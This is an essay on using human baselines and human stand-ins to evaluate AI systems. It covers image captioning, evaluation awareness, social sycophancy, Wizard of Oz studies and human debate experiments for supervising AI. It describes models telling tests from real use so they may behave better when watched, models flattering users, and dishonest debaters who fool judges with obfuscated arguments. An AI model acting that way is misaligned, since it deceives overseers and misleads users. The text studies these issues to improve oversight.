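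In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tried the method on a real system that captioned images. One component listed the objects and activities it detected. A language model, which did not see the image, turned the list into 500 possible captions, and a third component chose the best. Mechanical Turk workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images, and in separate tasks, workers rated the resulting captions. Like the language model, the workers who corrected its captions did not see the image.

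| Component that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Caption chooser | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the caption chooser. Multiplying the three separate improvements predicts 88.8% for the last row, so this calculation works quite well on average here, but it fails for individual images. In one, a teddy bear wore glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the detected activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%.

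The small effect of correcting the language model doesn't prove that the model was good, because workers could only remove bad captions from its list, while a full stand-in could have written better ones. The caption chooser was also limited. For 19% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten they saw. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on the complete procedure, far less than it would have cost to build three better components to see which one helped.

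A program can take the person's place when it has the right answer. Wei and colleagues told their household agents after each action whether it had succeeded, which the agents otherwise had to judge from images. This raised success by 7 to 12 points, at least three times the gain from telling them the true state of the objects in view. Judging the results of actions was therefore a more serious weakness than recognising objects.

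### Recognising a test

Human answers can also serve as a comparison when judging a model's conduct. One example is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a safety test could behave better in it than it normally would.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. Each model's score is an AUROC, the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more like a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Li and colleagues report that the best scores in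 an earlier study, by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

A human baseline would help explain such a score. If people who read the same transcripts scored 0.9, the model would be detecting about as much as an attentive reader, and test designers could ask readers which details revealed the tests. If people scored only 0.6, the model would be using cues that people miss, which would be much harder to remove.

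Li and colleagues use a labelled fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model, because a fixed set can lower a model's score by up to 0.08. For a fair comparison, people should also get labelled examples to practise on, and they should read the same transcripts as the models. A different mix of transcripts could shift the score, because all the models judged real work by Claude models to look less like a test than real work by other models.

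What a person should answer is less obvious for other parts of a model's self-knowledge. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues tested situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of what it is and what it can do. They had people answer as if they were the model, because a person who truthfully said that they have a body would be marked wrong. The resulting score is hardly a human level of self-knowledge, since it measures how much people know about language models and how consistently they play the part.

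### Taking the user's side

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides more human figures. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's self-image. The researchers gave eight models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly in earlier studies of human and AI advice. GPT-4o labelled all the answers, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample.

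| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Offers emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, not action | 53% | 17% |

Accepting the user's assumptions is the models' most frequent behaviour, but it is also the one on which they differ least from people. They differ most in their use of indirect language.

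A second test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Where the community had blamed the poster, the models disagreed in 42% of cases on average. A model that blamed everybody would score a perfect 0% on this measure, so we also need to know how often a model blames posters whom the community cleared. When asked for a one-word verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash excused only 18% of the posters whom the community had blamed, the lowest rate of the eight models, but it also blamed 47% of those whom the community had cleared.

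*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 11 models and measured how often an answer endorsed what the user had done. People did so in 39% of the answers that took a clear side. The models did so "47% more", which would mean 57% if the figure is a ratio, or 86% if it is in percentage points. The paper labels its chart with differences from the human rate, which suggests percentage points. On posts where Reddit had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, compared with 0% for people.

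That 0% results from how the researchers selected posts and doesn't measure how individuals behave. They chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be wrong, so the collective answer could never side with the poster. If one in five readers privately did, the fair human figure for a single answer would be 20%. Unlike the model, the people were also writing in public to strangers, and many of the human answers in the study were the ones that got the most votes. A friend giving advice in private might well be gentler.

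Newer work shows that the model's side of the comparison also varies. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares consumer chat apps with developer interfaces and finds that sycophancy depends on which one a researcher tests. A 2026 version of the first study added a check that doesn't need a human verdict. It presents a moral conflict from each party's side in turn. *When the market asks no price* reports that models told both parties they were right in 48% of cases.

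### From common to acceptable

The fact that people do something too does not make it acceptable, because what people commonly do is often wrong. Many drivers exceed the speed limit, but that does not justify a self-driving car doing so. A model can also differ from people without being at fault. For example, admitting ignorance far more often than people do makes a model better.

Cheng and colleagues write that their goal is "not to define ideal model behavior" and that their human answers probably reflect American norms. But others can easily treat a descriptive figure as a standard. The study of access modes, for example, calls the same kind of Reddit verdict a "normative benchmark".

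Participants in a study also face different stakes from employees and deployed agents. A person who plays an office agent and deletes a colleague's files to meet a deadline knows that the files aren't real. They may be more reckless than at work because they can't lose their job, or more careful because a researcher is watching. A deployed agent has no job to lose either, but it may have access to real files. The rate at which participants delete files is therefore not a measure of how often employees or the deployed agent would do so.

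Models can also make far more decisions than one person, but scale alone doesn't make a model more harmful than the people it replaces. Suppose a certain fault occurs in one decision in 10,000. An employee who makes 20 such decisions each working day commits it about once every two years, while a model that makes ten million a day commits it 1,000 times a day. Ten million people who each make one decision a day would also commit it 1,000 times, so the total stays the same if the model only replaces them. At the same fault rate, the model does more harm if it leads to many more decisions, if nobody checks its work as a manager would, or if its faults are correlated.

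Correlation between answers matters a lot for advice. Suppose three friends would each endorse an action 39% of the time, independently of one another. Someone who asks all three hears unanimous approval about 6% of the time. If a model also endorses 39% of actions but always repeats its verdict, someone who asks it three times hears unanimous approval 39% of the time. Asking the three friends therefore protects against bad advice in a way that asking the model three times does not, even though each friend and the model endorse actions at the same rate.

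Defenders of human reference rates can reply that a model's rate is even harder to interpret without a human rate to compare it to. Someone who knew only that models accept the assumptions in 90% of questions might demand that models challenge nearly all of those assumptions. The human rate of 60% suggests that many of them are reasonable, or at least that ordinary advisers accept them. This is a good reason to collect human rates, but it doesn't make 60% the right target.

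Researchers have to study a behaviour's effects to find out whether it is harmful. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality. The version published in Science (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even a single conversation with a sycophantic AI reduced people's willingness to take responsibility. These effects would be a reason to change the model even if people gave equally flattering advice.

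## Experiments in which people play the machine's part

In most of the studies so far, the person replaced a machine that already existed. Researchers also have people play machines that nobody has built yet. Designers do this to see how users would treat a machine before paying to have it built. Safety researchers do it to learn, before very capable AI exists, whether a way of supervising it would work.

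### The Wizard of Oz method

In a Wizard of Oz experiment, participants use a system they believe is automatic, while a hidden person produces some or all of its responses. John F. Kelley coined the name around 1980 at Johns Hopkins University, after the man behind the curtain in L. Frank Baum's novel. The idea dates back at least to the 1960s, when the design researcher Nigel Cross studied "simulated" computer-aided design systems in which a human operator answered users over closed-circuit television.

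Kelley wanted to build a program that could keep a calendar by following typed English requests. Many computer scientists and linguists thought that understanding ordinary language would take an enormous dictionary. Kelley worked in stages:

1. Participants typed requests to what they thought was a working program. Kelley, out of sight, looked everything up and wrote every reply by hand.
2. Kelley wrote code to handle the requests collected so far, ran more sessions, and stepped in only where the code fell short.
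3. In the end the program ran by itself while Kelley watched.

After 16 trials, further sessions added hardly any new words or sentence patterns. The program recognised between 86% and 97% of what people typed, depending on the measure.

Kelley let participants believe they were typing to a computer because he needed the sentences they would type to one, and people may phrase things differently for a person. The narrow subject helped too, because there are only so many ways to ask about an appointment. Facebook's M also used people to do what its unfinished software couldn't, but its users could ask for almost anything, and the software never became able to replace those people.

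A Wizard of Oz experiment is mainly a study of users. Kelley learned what people would ask for by writing replies by hand, but had to finish the program to show that software could provide it.

### Testing oversight with people only

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed a similar substitution for AI safety in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Their main example is debate, a method in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a person decides which one won. Training rewards the winner. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, the systems should learn to give true answers, even to questions the judge could not have answered alone.

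Whether debate works depends partly on the judge, whose biases a clever debater could exploit. AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using two human debaters and a human judge. This would let social scientists study the judges immediately, without machine learning.

They call this a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique, except that the substitution is not secret, because the aim is to test whether the judge can identify the truth. But a judge dealing with people can pick up clues that an AI might not give, such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to invent a plausible lie.

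Irving and Askell describe a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, one pixel chosen by each. In informal play the honest debater usually won, by forcing the disagreement onto smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But a judge could also ask each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This is easy for an honest person and hard for a liar, so the honest player wins for a reason that may not apply to an AI.

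They also tried a few debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who sat in on the debate believed the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a later debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest expert. Irving and Askell don't treat these games as data. Their main worry about such experiments is that a method will work with people and then fail with AI.

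### Splitting a question among people who see little of it

Ought, which later released ICE, used people to test how much a group can achieve when each person does a small piece without knowing the whole, because iterated amplification relies on this kind of splitting. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in the extended version, 100 copies of its own.

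By mid-2018, Ought had tried this only informally, with one user at a time. Later that year it ran seven one-hour group sessions with a web app called Mosaic. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. A participant saw one question or subquestion at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or split it further for others. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the work, but this proved too difficult, so software did it.

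The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought reports that groups working this way need at least one to two hours for a question that one person can answer in 5 to 10 minutes, and the sessions were too short for that. The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limits on how much text participants could read and write, for example 400 characters each way. It concluded that splitting up thought seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

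Relay, a second project, imposed less structure. Participants took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes and then left notes for the next person. The project received 98 sign-ups, and participants took 281 turns on 40 puzzles and solved four.

Several things may explain the poor result. The average puzzle got only seven turns, or 70 minutes of work. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, and strangers sometimes introduced bugs that later participants inherited. Newcomers also tried to get as far as they could in their ten minutes, when tidying up for the next person would have been more useful. *solving math problems by relay*, a later discussion of the project, says there isn't much to conclude, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could each have been responsible. Ought could have narrowed down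 the cause by giving similar people the same puzzles to solve alone, with the same total time.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's third experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), had a clearer measure of success. It tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell if its conclusion is true.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then defended the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the whole claim counted as true only if every step passed.

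| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges learned something from the arguments, but the results depend heavily on the cut-offs for each row, which Ought chose after seeing the data so as to accept few false claims. With other cut-offs, accuracy in the last row falls to 55%, close to guessing. People disagreed widely about the same step. The difference between the last two rows is also too small to show that splitting the argument further helped.

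One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations described the characters as "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The review made clear in several places that they were older (for instance, it mentioned that one was a college graduate), but no short quotation showed this. Rebuttals could consist only of quotations, so the second expert couldn't explain the mistake. Ought suggested allowing explanations in rebuttals and building larger trees of claims.

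Errors build up in larger trees, as they do in iterated amplification. The full arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If each step of a true claim is equally likely to pass, independently of the others, then accepting 42% of true claims means that each step passes about 81% of the time. At that rate, the method would accept only about 1.5% of true claims if the arguments had 20 steps. Larger arguments therefore help only if each step becomes much easier to judge, or if one wrong verdict no longer causes the whole claim to be rejected.

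### Physics debates and the flaw nobody can find

A team at OpenAI took up Irving and Askell's proposal in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about short, tricky physics questions. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One expert defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

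The team ran debates to find ways the liar could win, rather than to measure an average, then changed the rules and tried again. In free-form debates, the liar often dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak point. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably find the truth. The team therefore had the debaters break their arguments into short claims and pursue one disputed claim at a time.

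The liars then exploited ambiguous wording. One argued that as the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. It does displace more if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but not if it means the ice and air together. Whichever part the opponent attacked, the liar could switch to the meaning that made that part true.

The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about the later arguments, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. People can't be copied as an AI system can, so the team devised substitutes for human debaters. In one, the debaters agree in good faith to go back and replay the debate if an answer seems to have shifted. In another, which the team had not tested, a teammate who has been out of the room answers the same question.

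The researchers could not solve the next problem, which Barnes and Christiano call "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, and neither debater knows where. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that it has prime factors. The liar picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to know something about the factors, and finding them is extremely hard. (In this case a judge might notice that the two arguments are of very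 different kinds. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano could find no such giveaway.)

The trick is easy to repeat. The liar keeps asserting relevant subclaims that each have about an even chance of being true. Eventually some will be false, and the liar can use those to support the wrong answer. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge can check ten at random, the chance of finding it is 1%. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and thought the problem might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

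### Debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) measured judges' accuracy directly, using hard questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. They hired 14 writers to argue for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one, then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question to choose between the two. Some workers saw only the roughly 5,000-word story. Others also saw passages the writers had selected, and others saw the story, the passages and the arguments.

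The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. For the largest group of questions, about half of them, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% with the passages added, and 72% with both the passages and the arguments.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, tested whether the arguments had failed because they didn't respond to each other. Writers added rebuttals, and 16 judges selected for their accuracy had up to five minutes for each decision. The judges chose the right answer 72% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 75% of the time with neither, a difference that could be due to chance.

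*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result with a different design. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges saw only the quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal, but they could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge talked to one expert, who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in the expert roles.

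| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The figures are the judges' accuracy. When people argue, debate's ten-point advantage is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues began the consultancies months after the first debates, with a somewhat different set of people, so the comparison is imperfect.

A judge's score was log₂ of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, so answering 50% immediately would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where judges would have done better on average by answering 50% immediately. Judges in those conditions were usually right, but confident mistakes and extra rounds lowered their scores by more than their correct answers raised them.

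These results are compatible with those of Parrish and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has good evidence, and found that they don't. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one who may be lying. They didn't test how judges would do with the quotations alone, so part of the benefit of debate may come from the opponent revealing quotations that a lying consultant would have hidden. In 52% of the failed human consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant.

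### What model debaters have shown since

Researchers can now run these debates with models, often with a weaker model as the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, call the results mixed. In 2024, a team led by Akbir Khan found that debate helps when the judge can't see the story. A team led by Zachary Kenton found little or no benefit when the judge has all the information. This pattern fits the human results, and suggests that much of the gain comes from revealing evidence the judge can't see.

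Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this debate with a consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution without a critic. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

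So it was too broad to conclude from Parrish and colleagues' results that debate doesn't help a judge who has the evidence. But Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided most of the benefit and that removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, much as rebuttals had added nothing for Parrish and colleagues.

The null result for GPT-4 in 2023 was also specific to that model. GPT-4 repeated its quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues expected debate to become more useful as models got better at arguing. The three pairings that benefited in 2026 were the most capable of the five, which is consistent with that expectation.

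Obfuscated arguments remain a problem for debates that split a question into parts. Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can easily set the honest one a far harder task, and work featured by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the problem the same way. Theorists have proposed a remedy called prover-estimator debate, which Elasky and colleagues' experiments don't test.

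### From human players to future machines

To apply any of these human results to a future AI system, one has to assume that:

- the people are about as able, relative to the task and the judge, as the system will be;
- they have similar incentives and pursue them as hard;
- when the procedure fails, the procedure is at fault and not the people carrying it out.

A machine's ability is hard for people to match because it has many parts. Michael and colleagues' debaters knew more than the judges only because they had read a story. A future system might reason in ways the judge can't follow, and Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear that their result would carry over to such a system. People also fall short of machines in ways that have little to do with intelligence. They can't be copied for cross-examination, and they get flustered when they have 90 seconds to read a question and write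 a reply.

Relay shows how hard it can be to attribute the poor results of splitting up work to the procedure. Some researchers still take such results as a warning. They accept that assembly lines and markets divide some work very well, but argue that a safety plan that splits every problem works only if all the resulting subproblems can be divided too, and that a single exception could ruin it.

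Defenders reply that the proposal relies on a very large number of machine calls, with software reusing the answers to common subquestions, and that nobody expected a handful of people to solve hard problems this way. The difference in scale is large. In Ought's thought experiment, one person has 100 assistants, each of whom has 100 more, for a total of 10,101 workers. At 15 minutes each, they would work about 2,500 hours, compared with about 50 hours for all seven Mosaic sessions together.

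This is a good reason not to treat Mosaic as a refutation, but it can't excuse every failure. If no result with a few people could count against the method, a success would be weak evidence for it. The film-review experiment also suggests that scale can make results worse. A fairer test would check whether accuracy rises as the tree of subquestions grows, while each person still sees the same small amount of text. If it does, there is some reason to expect more from larger trees. Ought wanted to show this but could not, partly because its two sizes of tree were so similar and some judges of the larger trees saw more text.

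Incentives raise the opposite concern, that people are too honest or too weak at debating to test the procedure hard. Most people have little practice at defending a falsehood for an hour, and they may give up once the debate goes badly. Parrish and colleagues paid writers of the first set of arguments $0.50 each time a judge chose their wrong answer and only $0.10 for a right one. This rewards effort at deception but doesn't make the writers more skilled at it. A training process could try thousands of tactics and keep whichever fooled the judge. Michael and colleagues accept that their 84% may be too high because their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies.

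A human success is therefore weaker evidence than a human failure. If an ordinary expert can deceive the judge, a more capable system probably can too. But the honest side would also improve. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater might have found. The obfuscated argument is more worrying because its success doesn't depend on a careless opponent. Barnes and Christiano's explanation of why it works applies to any honest debater, human or machine, who can't find the flaw in a reasonable time.
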